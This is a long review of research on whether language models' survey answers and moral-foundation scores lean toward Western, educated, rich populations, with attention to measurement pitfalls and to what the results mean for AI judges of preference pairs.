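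All nine models matched the American public worse than any of the 60 groups did. The typical gap between a model and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The results for education and income depended on the model. The table shows Wasserstein scores for davinci, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text, and for two models tuned further to follow instructions or human feedback.

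| Group | davinci (OpenAI) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.812 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.789 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.813 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.790 | 0.708 |

Only text-davinci-003 fits the "educated" and "rich" parts of the acronym. The other two models were closer to Americans with little schooling and low incomes. The differences between groups are small, at most about 0.03, while every group's score for text-davinci-003 is roughly 0.3 short of a perfect match. This model therefore represented American postgraduates poorly, though slightly better than it represented other groups.

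Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer as a member of each group in turn, for 22 of the groups, on 500 questions where these groups often disagree. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the group they were imitating, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

### Why a certain model matches nobody

The model text-davinci-003 scored so low partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is closer to a caricature of liberals' opinions than to their actual opinions.

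On a yes/no question, a model that is certain of "yes" gets a Wasserstein score equal to the share of the group that says yes. If 60% of the group says yes, the model scores 0.60, even though it agrees with the majority. A model that gives each answer 50% scores 0.90 for the same group. Few groups are close to unanimous on poll questions, so a model that is certain of its answers rarely scores well, while a model with no opinion can score quite well. This, rather than a better understanding of Americans, is probably why ada, the smallest model in the study with 350 million parameters, scored higher than text-davinci-003 for every group.

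Durmus and colleagues found the same problem on a question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. Their model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. The share of people who chose it was 41.2% in the United States, 48.7% in Turkey and 83.1% in Russia. The model was closest to the Americans, but on this question the gap between them was about 40 percentage points, compared with 7.5 between the Americans and the Turks.

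A model's certainty can also affect which group it matches most closely. A model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers best matches groups whose members disagree, while a model that puts most of its probability on one answer best matches groups whose members mostly choose that answer. If American postgraduates agree with one another more than people without a high school diploma do, this could explain part of the difference between davinci and text-davinci-003, even if both models favored the same answers.

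Answer probabilities may also be a poor guide to what a model has learned about the spread of opinion. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with a simulated biased coin. The models' next-word probabilities matched the stated bias poorly, but the models did much better when they wrote out the percentages or produced a sequence of 30 flips. The same weakness could affect AI judges whose labels come from next-word probabilities. A judge might correctly estimate, when writing out percentages, that a pair of responses would divide the public 60/40 and still produce a label close to 1.

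### Newer models and stated percentages

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 144 World Values Survey questions for 66 countries. They asked each model to write out a percentage for every option instead of using its answer probabilities, and scored the results with the same Wasserstein formula as OpinionQA.

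GPT-5 had the best average score across countries, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 was closest to public opinion in the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and furthest from opinion in Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). The home country of a model's developer made little difference. When Liu and colleagues asked in English without naming a country, all eight models were closer to German opinion than to Chinese opinion, including those from Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek's two models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

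Some countries are easier to match than others because their people give fairly typical answers. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues averaged the answers of all the countries and checked how well this global average matched each one. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the global average did, and it matched some developed countries better, but it matched most countries worse. The global average is therefore a better guide to opinion in Egypt or Libya than the answers DeepSeek-R1 gives when no country is named. The global average also matched Chile better than the model did, so the model's high score there probably comes more from Chileans giving typical answers than from any special affinity with Chile.

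Asking for percentages also changes what the test measures. A model that writes "31% would choose the first option" is describing a population. Since the question names no country, the result may show whose opinions the model uses as the default, which isn't the same as the model's own lean. GPT-5 may have scored well simply because it contains more information about opinion surveys. The 2024 benchmark paper found that models could often describe a group's answers more accurately than they could imitate them.

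Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested imitation more directly. They told three small models, from the United States, Poland and China, to answer World Values Survey questions as 63 types of people defined by country, sex, age and education. None of the models did best on its home country, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on Chinese people. Qwen3-4B has about a third as many parameters as the other two, so this may reflect its size more than its Chinese training. The researchers then trained the Polish model further on the five types of people it had imitated worst. It improved on all five, but its worst results shifted from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

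### Separating countries from the people in them

If models agree more with graduates, and Sweden has more graduates than Bulgaria, a model's opinions could look closer to Swedes' than to Bulgarians' even if nationality made no difference. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested this in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, using the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They preferred it to the older World Values Survey partly because that survey's questions and results are probably in models' training data.

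They put the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each question 20 times, in English, and kept each model's most common answer. They then scored every respondent from 0 to 1 on how closely their answers matched the model's. This method allows comparisons between people who differ in several ways at once, but it can't show whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion in a country.

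Averaged across the models, scores rose with education, with a jump between people with master's degrees and those with doctorates. They also rose with income. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest to get by. The widest gap for any personal characteristic was between religious groups, with Protestants scoring 0.051 higher than Muslims. The gap between Sweden, the highest-scoring country, and Bulgaria, the lowest, was larger, at 0.090.

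Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 characteristics, to check whether the make-up of each population explained the differences between countries. The spread between countries shrank by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model. Living in Sweden rather than Bulgaria, for example, therefore seems to matter beyond education, age, occupation and the other characteristics.

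This conclusion calls for caution because the reweighting worked least well for religious denomination, the characteristic with the widest gap. The survey's income groups also rank households within their own country, so a Bulgarian household in the top tenth counts the same as a Swedish one, although it is usually much poorer. The result shows that differences in the mix of people can't explain most of the gap between countries, but it doesn't rule out national wealth as an explanation.

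Country alone accounted for 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. This was about as much as all 15 characteristics together, or more. The best predictions used both country and the characteristics, and accounted for 28% to 43%. Most of the variation was therefore between people who shared the same country and characteristics.

The effect of country also depended on the questions. The survey includes 21 questions about general personal values, such as how important it is to help other people or to follow rules. For most models, including the GPT and DeepSeek ones, country mattered much less on these questions than when the questions also covered practical issues such as climate change and trust in the European Parliament. This matters for AI judges because written principles tend to be general, while contested pairs concern particular cases.

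### A good score for sitting in the middle

Wightman and colleagues' scores are better for comparing groups than for comparing models, because the scoring formula gives higher scores to models that choose the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5 scores 0.75 on average, while one that always answers 10 scores 0.55. Mistral Large and one of the Claude Opus models tended to choose the middle (the paper names Opus 4.7 in one place and Opus 4.6 in another). The overall scores, which ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, therefore don't show that Claude is the most European.

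The same problem can affect comparisons between groups, because some groups choose extreme answers more often than others. Wightman and colleagues checked this by scoring an imaginary model that always picked the midpoint. That model didn't reproduce the main patterns, although the problem may account for part of the result for some groups.

Respondents who lived on farms or in the countryside matched the models' opinions more closely than those in cities. People who spent little or no time online were among the best matched, along with the heaviest users. These findings don't fit a simple explanation in which models echo the privileged or the people who write most of the internet.

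### Which letters of WEIRD the polls support

The label "Western" has the most consistent support, since models from American, Chinese and European companies all tend to have opinions closer to those of people in Western countries than in most others. The match varies among Western countries, though, and within Europe it is closer for Nordic and central European countries than for Baltic and Balkan ones.

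The evidence for "educated" and "rich" is also fairly good for current models in Europe, where both patterns appear among individuals. The effects are modest, though, and the American results from 2023 show that they don't hold for every model. Differences between rich and poor countries are larger, but these studies can't separate wealth from Western culture either.

"Industrialized" and "democratic" describe countries, so comparing individuals within a country can't test for a skew toward either. Comparing countries doesn't help much either, because most of the industrialized democracies in these surveys are also rich or Western. Japan would be a useful test because it isn't Western, but one country isn't enough to support a conclusion.

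Religion divided Europeans more than education or income did, although the acronym does not include it. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples partly explain this, because most models either support equal rights on these questions or refuse to answer. A Muslim in Germany may therefore find a model's judgments less familiar than Germany's high average suggests.

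## Tests from moral psychology

Opinion polls measure views on one issue at a time. Tests from moral psychology measure how much people care about general considerations that come up in many issues, such as preventing harm, standing by the family or obeying parents. These tests are closer than polls to what an AI judge does, because a judge told to pick the wiser of two responses has to weigh, for example, a user's happiness against a father's wishes.

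### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire and its revision

Most of these tests come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed to explain why people disagree about right and wrong. According to the theory, all cultures build their moralities on the same few intuitions but develop them differently. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 items covering five of these intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives tend to score higher on the other three.

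When researchers tried a short version of the MFQ in 27 countries, people's patterns of answers differed too much for national scores to be meaningfully compared. Atari, Haidt and colleagues therefore developed a replacement, the MFQ-2, with data from 25 populations (*Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, 2023). Respondents rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The new version splits fairness into equality and proportionality, because many people who want rewards to match effort don't particularly want equal incomes, and vice versa.

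The main comparison covered 3,902 people in 19 countries. The table shows how strongly each foundation correlated with a country's cultural distance from the United States.

| Foundation | What one of the statements is about | Correlation with distance from the US |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Caring for people in emotional pain | 0.16 |
| Equality | Giving everyone the same income | 0.16 |
| Proportionality | More money for people who work harder | 0.18 |
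| Loyalty | Teaching children loyalty to their country | 0.25 |
| Authority | Obedience to parents | 0.15 |
| Purity | Chastity as a virtue | 0.43 |

All six correlations are positive, although the one for equality could be due to chance. A high care score is therefore not a sign of WEIRD values. For example, Egypt (4.38) and Nigeria (4.32) score higher on care than New Zealand (3.84). The clearest sign of WEIRD values is a low purity score, since national averages range from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt. But purity is the only foundation that failed the test of whether scores mean the same thing in different countries. About 40% of the parameters for how high people rate each purity item differed between countries, which is above the accepted limit of 25%.

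### Chinese and American models

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave the MFQ-2 to ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. They compared the answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people. They first standardized each respondent's ratings to remove any general tendency to rate everything high or low and leave only relative priorities.

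All 20 models resembled the Americans more than the Chinese. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical priorities, the models scored about 0.18 higher with the Americans, and this gap was no smaller for Chinese models. Neither language nor cultural prompting reversed it. Based on the reported effects, switching a model from English and an American persona to Chinese and a Chinese persona would shrink the gap from roughly 0.21 to 0.14. The models were also closer to the Americans across 19 World Values Survey questions about which actions are justifiable, largely because they were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

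Haslett and colleagues trace the MFQ-2 result to care, which the models and the American respondents rated above everything else, while the Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings. Leaving out the care items removed about a third of the difference. They suggest that training models to be harmless could raise their ratings for care, because harm is the opposite of care. That may well be right, but rating care highest doesn't make the models especially Western, because care is also the highest-rated foundation in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. Comparing only China and the United States can therefore make a widely shared priority look American.

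Even the average Chinese answers matched individual Americans slightly better than they matched individual Chinese people. Chinese respondents apparently had less in common with one another. If so, many plausible sets of priorities would look a little American by this measure. That can't fully explain the models' lean toward Americans, which was much larger for every model than for the Chinese average.

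In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used a test closer to judging, made up of 116 short scenes in which somebody does something questionable, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis had 21 models rate how wrong each act was, from 0 to 4, and compared their ratings with those of a national sample of Americans. On average, the models were harsher than the Americans on violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient on violations of loyalty, authority and purity. The largest gap was on loyalty. At nearly every company, larger and more capable models were further from the American average.

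This is a liberal lean by American standards, and the test included no other country. But loyalty and purity scores tend to be higher in countries culturally distant from the United States. Models more lenient than Americans about disloyalty are presumably even further from the views of people in most of those countries.

### Results that don't fit a Western pattern

The earliest large test, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), got quite different results. It gave the original MFQ to Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The human comparison groups were 1,613 anonymous visitors to a research website, 7,226 American college students and 478 South Korean students, each divided into liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each distance in the table is the sum of the differences on the five foundations.

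| Model | Closest group | Distance to that group | Distance to American liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Korean conservatives | 0.90 | 4.38 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | Anonymous conservatives | 1.23 | 4.83 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | Korean moderates | 1.82 | 3.87 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | American conservatives | 2.60 | 7.37 |
| GPT-3 Curie | Korean conservatives | 3.50 | 6.53 |

None of the five was closest to liberals of any kind. DaVinci3 is apparently the same model as text-davinci-003, which put Joe Biden's approval above 99% in Santurkar and colleagues' study, so the two tests give nearly opposite impressions of its politics.

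I think the likeliest explanation is duller than a hidden conservatism.

Liberals rate care and fairness far above the other three moral foundations, while conservatives rate all five at similar levels. A model that gives much the same answer to every item will therefore look conservative whatever its training text contained, and DaVinci2's scores were fairly even. The original MFQ is also a poor tool for comparing Koreans with Americans.

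Studies in which models speak for other countries also conflict. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, asked GPT models to estimate the moral values of the average person in 48 countries and compared the estimates with a survey of more than 90,000 people. The models overestimated care and underestimated purity. The same team's conference abstract, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (2026), reports that the estimates were better for Western societies and especially poor for the Middle East. The low purity estimates may explain the Middle East result, because Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco have the highest purity scores in the MFQ-2 data.

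Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, also concludes that models represent Western countries better, after giving the MFQ-2 to six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with personas from 19 countries. Münker's own figures don't support this. The average error was 1.24 for South Africa and 1.32 for Nigeria, compared with 1.77 for New Zealand and 1.96 for Ireland. The five African countries average 1.42 and the five European ones 1.57. (Some of the errors for single models exceed 4, which is impossible for an average difference on a five-point scale, so the figures are useful only for ranking countries.)

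Japan had by far the largest error, 2.97. Japanese respondents gave the lowest average ratings of any country on five of the six foundations, and Münker, unlike Haslett and colleagues, didn't standardize the answers. A model could therefore have matched Japanese priorities exactly and still scored badly because it rated everything too high. Münker also found that some models' answers differed less between personas than real people's answers differ between countries, and this finding is more reliable.

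*Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues, 2023) had text-davinci-003 answer open questions as people of eight nationalities. A second model then placed the answers on the cultural map's axis from traditional to secular values. The answers were too traditional for six of the eight countries. The errors were smallest for Venezuela and Nigeria and largest for Japan and the Czech Republic. However, this analysis used answers to a question about the beliefs and practices most fundamental to the speaker's life. Religious people are likely to mention God in reply, while secular people may not think to mention God's absence. The answers from text-davinci-003 also explained 80% of the variation between age and sex groups in the United States, but only 1% in Nigeria.

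### Whether the questionnaires work on models

A control item with an obvious answer makes it easy to catch people who tick the same box throughout a questionnaire. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, applied this check to six open models and compared the models with 1,282 Norwegians. They calculated each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the digits 1 to 6.

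Three of the six models failed the check, including both of the models specialized for Norwegian. Some models had average scores close to the human ones even though their answers barely depended on the content of the items. The researchers then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant the most agreement instead of the least. Qwen3-8B's chance of passing fell from 99% to 30%, which suggests that it had been choosing digits by position rather than meaning. That left only Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

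Even for these two, reversing the scale roughly halved the distance from the Norwegian average. The measure was the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the model's five scores, μ is the Norwegian averages, and Σ describes how the scores vary together among Norwegians. A gap counts for less in a direction in which Norwegians differ a lot. With five scores, the average respondent's d² is about 5 by construction. Simply reversing the numbers on the scale lowered Gemma 4's d² from 5.42 to 2.80 and Qwen3-14B's from 8.98 to 4.42. Both models started farther from the Norwegian averages than the average respondent and ended up closer.

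On the individual scores, which range from 6 to 36 and are averaged here over both scale directions, Gemma 4 was about six points higher than Norwegians on care and fairness and close to them on the rest. Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model, scored 26.7 on purity against the Norwegians' 20.0. High purity is the opposite of a WEIRD profile, so this result does not fit well with Haslett and colleagues' finding that Chinese models answer like Americans.

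It's also unclear whether "care" means the same thing in a model as in a person. Norwegians who score high on care tend to score high on fairness (a correlation of 0.61), but fairness has almost no connection with authority (0.08). *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 12 of 14 models internally represent fairness as closer to authority than to care. This is only suggestive, because representations of moral language aren't the same as patterns in people's answers. But Kirgis found something similar in models' ratings. Models that were harsh on violations of care also tended to be harsh on those of authority and purity, while the link with fairness was weak. Kirgis suspects this comes from training models to avoid anything toxic, in which case a high care score may reflect caution about offensive content more than compassion.

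### Trolley problems and the language of the question

In a trolley problem, somebody must die, and the respondent chooses who. The Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues described in 2018, replaced the trolley with a self-driving car. It collected more than 40 million responses from people in about 200 countries. Most people everywhere preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Regions differed more on age. The preference for saving the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in much of Latin America.

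*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on such dilemmas. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans and for saving more lives, but often applied them more rigidly than people do. Because these preferences are so widespread, sharing them is little evidence for or against a Western skew. Age is a better test because cultures differ in how much they respect elders.

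Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated the dilemmas into many languages and found that how well models matched human preferences varied considerably by language. But language is only a rough guide to country, since a question in Spanish could come from Madrid or Lima. The Moral Machine's visitors were also volunteers rather than nationally representative samples.

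The language of the question also affects questionnaire results. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the same models gave different MFQ profiles in six languages, and for that reason uses the questionnaire only to supplement tests of behaviour. Haslett and colleagues cite a study by Meltem Aksoy in which models rated care, loyalty and purity higher in Western languages such as English and French than in Chinese and Japanese. Because Western populations usually have low purity scores, they take this as a sign that changing the language doesn't bring a model closer to the people who speak it. However, the difference between French and Japanese is in the same direction as in human responses to the MFQ-2, where French respondents scored higher than Japanese ones on all three foundations.

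Even when a model's answers shift in the right direction between languages, the shift can be too small. *Lessons Without Borders* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from the same stories in different languages. All but two of the models gave morals that varied less across languages than people's did, and those two were small models that matched human answers poorly. This task is closer to judging than a trolley problem is, because it involves interpreting a text instead of choosing between two fixed outcomes.

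### How moral weights could decide a label

Suppose a 24-year-old user works unpaid every evening in their parents' restaurant. They are exhausted and depressed and want to stop, but their father says family comes first. Response A tells them to protect their health and leave at the end of the month. Response B suggests working shorter shifts until the busy season ends and asking an aunt to talk to their father. The judge's principle is to choose the morally better response.

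Assume that A is better for care by 3 points, while B is better for loyalty and for authority by 2 points each. If questionnaire scores worked as weights, the result would be:

Advantage of A = 3 × care − 2 × loyalty − 2 × authority

The Norwegian averages are 26.7 for care, 21.6 for loyalty and 22.0 for authority, which gives −7.1, so B wins. Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care and close to the Norwegian averages on loyalty and authority. Using its care score with the Norwegian figures for the other two gives +11.8, so A wins. The same principle and responses therefore get the opposite label from the one based on the average values of Norway, a rich Western democracy.

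The flip happens only in fairly close cases. With the other numbers fixed, Gemma 4 and the Norwegians disagree when A's advantage on care is between about 2.6 and 3.3 points. Both choose A above that range and B below it. The MFQ has no score for autonomy, but Kirgis's scenes cover liberty, and models judged violations of it more harshly than Americans did, which would favour A further. But in a dispute about sex before marriage, Qwen3-14B, with its high purity score, might side with the parents.

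Real judges may not add up considerations like this. Someone who cares a lot about suffering could also prefer B, because the father may suffer too. The best available evidence that moral weights affect a model's choices comes from Abdulhai and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 prompts that raised its score on one foundation and then asked it to donate to a children's charity. It gave an average of $145 after the loyalty prompt, $88 after the harm prompt and $93 with no prompt. The prompts clearly affected its donations, but it's odd that a prompt about avoiding harm didn't increase giving to children in need. The loyalty prompt also mentioned sacrificing oneself for one's country, which could by itself encourage generosity.

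A more direct test would collect moral scores and labels from the same judge. *D3CODE* (2024) did this with people, who labelled texts for offensiveness and then filled in the MFQ-2. Giving AI judges the same questionnaire and a set of contested response pairs would show whether their moral scores predict which response they choose.

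## What changes when the wording, language or stated country changes

A model's questionnaire scores can help predict its labels only if they stay roughly the same when the questions change form. Andersen and Dichas's results cast doubt on that, since reversing the answer scale halved two models' distance from the Norwegian averages. Other researchers have varied the prompt's wording, its language or the country it names to find out how much of the Western lean comes from the models and how much from the way the questions are asked.

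### Three assumptions behind survey studies

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* that survey studies of models tend to rely on three assumptions. The first is stability, which means that a model's closeness to a culture doesn't depend on question format. The second is extrapolability, which means that closeness on a few issues predicts closeness on others. The third is steerability, which means that a prompt can make the model answer as people from a given culture would. They tested all three on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

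Researchers tested the stability of models' answers to 180 questions with four-point scales from GlobalOpinionQA. They changed only the format, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more, on average, than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114.

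This is less serious than it sounds, because one step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model reaches 0.114 by moving one step on about a third of the questions. A national average can't jump like that, because a whole sample of respondents would have to change their answers together. The researchers didn't test people with the same changes, though they cite evidence that the design of a rating scale affects people's answers too. Still, an AI judge also has to settle on an answer, so jumps like these could affect its labels.

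Khan and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to judging, in which the models rated job candidates based on their application letters. GPT-4o wrote 600 pairs of letters with the same content but opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Having a model explain its reasoning first changed the ratings significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. On individualism versus collectivism, the dimension most relevant to WEIRD values, explaining made no significant difference, but it did matter whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The researchers consider this change of role trivial, but a career coach might reasonably value self-promotion more than a hiring manager does.

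Results also depend on whether the model can declare a tie. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries and found that GPT-4o again favoured some of them when it had no neutral option, but chose "No preference" every time when it had one. This is a good reason to distrust headlines about how models value lives, but AI judges that produce preference labels usually have no neutral option. Whatever breaks the tie then determines the label, unless the judge gives both responses a probability close to 0.5.

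The test of extrapolability used a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions. The researchers sorted 65 countries into groups using all six, then checked whether fewer dimensions would produce the same groups. With only one or two, the match was close to chance. As they added more, it rose above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. That rise is partly guaranteed, because five of the six dimensions are nearly the full set.

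Groups based on people's answers failed this test just as groups based on the models' answers did, so the result reflects cultures more than models. People in two countries can share views on individualism but differ on saving for the future. A model's Western answers about abortion are therefore weak evidence of how it would judge a dispute over the care of elderly parents.

To test steerability, the researchers asked the models to answer the 180 questions as people from each of 15 countries would. They divided the average distance between the models' answers and the countries' answers by the average distance between two countries' answers. The ratio was 6.14 with a plain instruction and 1.94 with a prompt that software optimized on half the questions. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model prompted to imitate it.

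The figure of 6.14 is hard to believe. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, two countries are typically about 0.16 apart (0.114 × √2), and 6.14 times that is 0.99, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Random answers would be closer than that, so 6.14 and 0.114 probably come from different calculations. The ratio of 1.94 is more plausible and implies a gap of about 0.31, or roughly one step on the scale. Many individual respondents must be that far from their own country's average. The result is also compatible with Tao and colleagues' finding that cultural prompting helped GPT for most countries, because a model's answers can move closer to a country's and still be some way off.

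### Noise compared with the differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad compared the effect of wording with the differences between models, rather than between countries. In a paper from August 2026, they asked 12 models the ten questions behind the cultural map, which they had rebuilt with data from 88 countries. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open models, including AceGPT, built for Arabic, and four from Chinese developers.

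Each model received every question under 30 different instructions. These combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person" or "a world citizen", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The researchers also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

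noise-to-signal ratio = (seed variation + wording variation) / variation between models

Each term in the ratio is a standard deviation. For example, when Mistral-7B rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, its answers had a standard deviation of 2.26 across seeds and 3.74 across wordings. The models' average answers had a standard deviation of 1.90, so the ratio is (2.26 + 3.74) / 1.90 = 3.16. When the ratio is above 1, a single run can't reliably distinguish the model from the average model on that question.

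The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question for which the researchers could calculate it (42%). The question about abortion was the least reliable. Larger models weren't always steadier. The ratio exceeded 1 on six questions for GPT-4o, two for GPT-4o-mini and none for the small Qwen2.5-3B.

Adding the two standard deviations somewhat exaggerates the noise. Standard deviations from independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which would lower Mistral's ratio to 2.30 and GPT-4o-mini's ratio on national pride from 1.18 to 0.86. Claude's ratios, however, are too low because Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't vary its seed.

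Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. For comparison, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also 2.4 units apart under the neutral tone. A friendlier prompt could easily change how models rank by their position on the map.

Two models couldn't be placed on the map because they refused some of the questions. Llama3.1-8B didn't rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 instructions, and AceGPT didn't answer the question about national pride. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, with scores from 0.88 for Gemma2-2B to 6.05 for GPT-4o-mini. All ten were also above the average country, which scores 0.38 by the map's formula. On the other axis, six were on the secular side and four on the traditional side. The skew that remains here is towards tolerance and autonomy, and it doesn't clearly extend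 to secular values.

Noise could swamp this many measurements even though every model leaned the same way. This is because the ratio's denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal, measures variation between models and contains no data about countries. If every model gave similar, very Western answers, that variation would be small and the ratio could be high, even though all of them were far from Pakistani opinion. A high ratio makes it hard to rank the models, but not to distinguish their answers from those of Pakistanis.

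All the questions were in English, however, even for the Arabic and Chinese models. English itself might have pulled their answers towards the West.

### Asking in another language

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) covers ten mostly larger models, 11 languages and 63 questions (39 from the World Values Survey and 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire), for a total of 332,640 responses. Some prompts used the local language and asked for a human's point of view. Others asked for the point of view of a person from a particular country, either in the local language or in English. The table uses average correlations to show how well the models' answers tracked the differences between countries.

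| Prompt | World Values Survey questions | Hofstede's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, country named | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, country named | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Naming a country brought the models' answers closer to that country's than using its language did, and it worked best in English. Changing the language changed the answers about as much as naming a country did, but often not on the questions where countries differ most. Countries disagree sharply about whether homosexuality is justifiable, with a standard deviation of 0.59 times the mean, but the same ratio for the models' answers across languages was only 0.10. The models' answers varied much more (0.42) on the importance of knowing about science in daily life, where countries differ less (0.22).

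Under nearly every prompt, the models' answers were also closest to those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. When the models answered in Hindi, their answers to 23 of the questions correlated at 0.25 with Indian averages and 0.70 with American ones. When they were asked in English for an Indian person's view, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.72. The exception was the Arab perspective, but even when the models adopted it in English, their answers were closer to those of Iranians (0.67) than to those of Egyptians (0.48).

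Japan's place in this group is consistent with a Western lean, because Japanese people's own answers to these questions correlate strongly with those of Germans. A model that resembles Germans will therefore resemble the Japanese too.

Some of the instability may come from ambiguity about whose view the model should give. With prompts that didn't specify a human point of view, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, with the explanation that an AI doesn't need any. The researchers therefore left these prompts out of their comparisons with people.

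Making models more fluent in a language may not be enough to make that language work better as a cue. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic, and compared the proportion in favour with the real proportion. Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the real proportions more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the match got worse as language skills improved. These trends rest on only three models per developer.

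Self-consistency, the correlation between a model's answers when it is asked about the same topics repeatedly, was a better predictor of the match. This is partly because random noise in a model's answers lowers their correlation with every country's opinions. If two runs of a model correlate at 0.36, the expected correlation between one run and any country's opinions is at most √0.36 = 0.6, however well the model's underlying answers match. But this noise doesn't explain why a model would look more like the United States than like Denmark.

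In Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than they matched the Dutch. In Danish, three of the six matched Americans better than Danes, while in Portuguese none matched Americans better than the Portuguese and Brazilians. *LLMs and Cultural Values* instead found a slightly higher correlation for the Netherlands (0.84) than for the United States (0.81) when prompts were in Dutch. The two studies used different questions and methods. Both found that answers in Dutch are Western, but they differ on which Western country the answers resemble most.

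Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked whether using local languages keeps countries as far apart as they really are. In April 2026 they reported the results of putting 13 questions to GPT-4o-mini in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. The questions asked whether acts such as divorce, tax evasion and political violence can be justified, on a scale from 1 to 10. For every pair of countries, they calculated a distance:

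d = √[(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two countries' scores on question i, and n is the number of questions. The distances were calculated once from people's average answers and once from the model's. WEIRD countries and other countries were mostly closer together in the model's answers than in people's, while the distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

The shrinkage came mainly from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers varied much less between countries than people's. Its answers about political violence, though, varied more than people's. On bribery and tax evasion, its answers were stricter than people's in almost every country, which doesn't fit a simple division between WEIRD countries and the rest.

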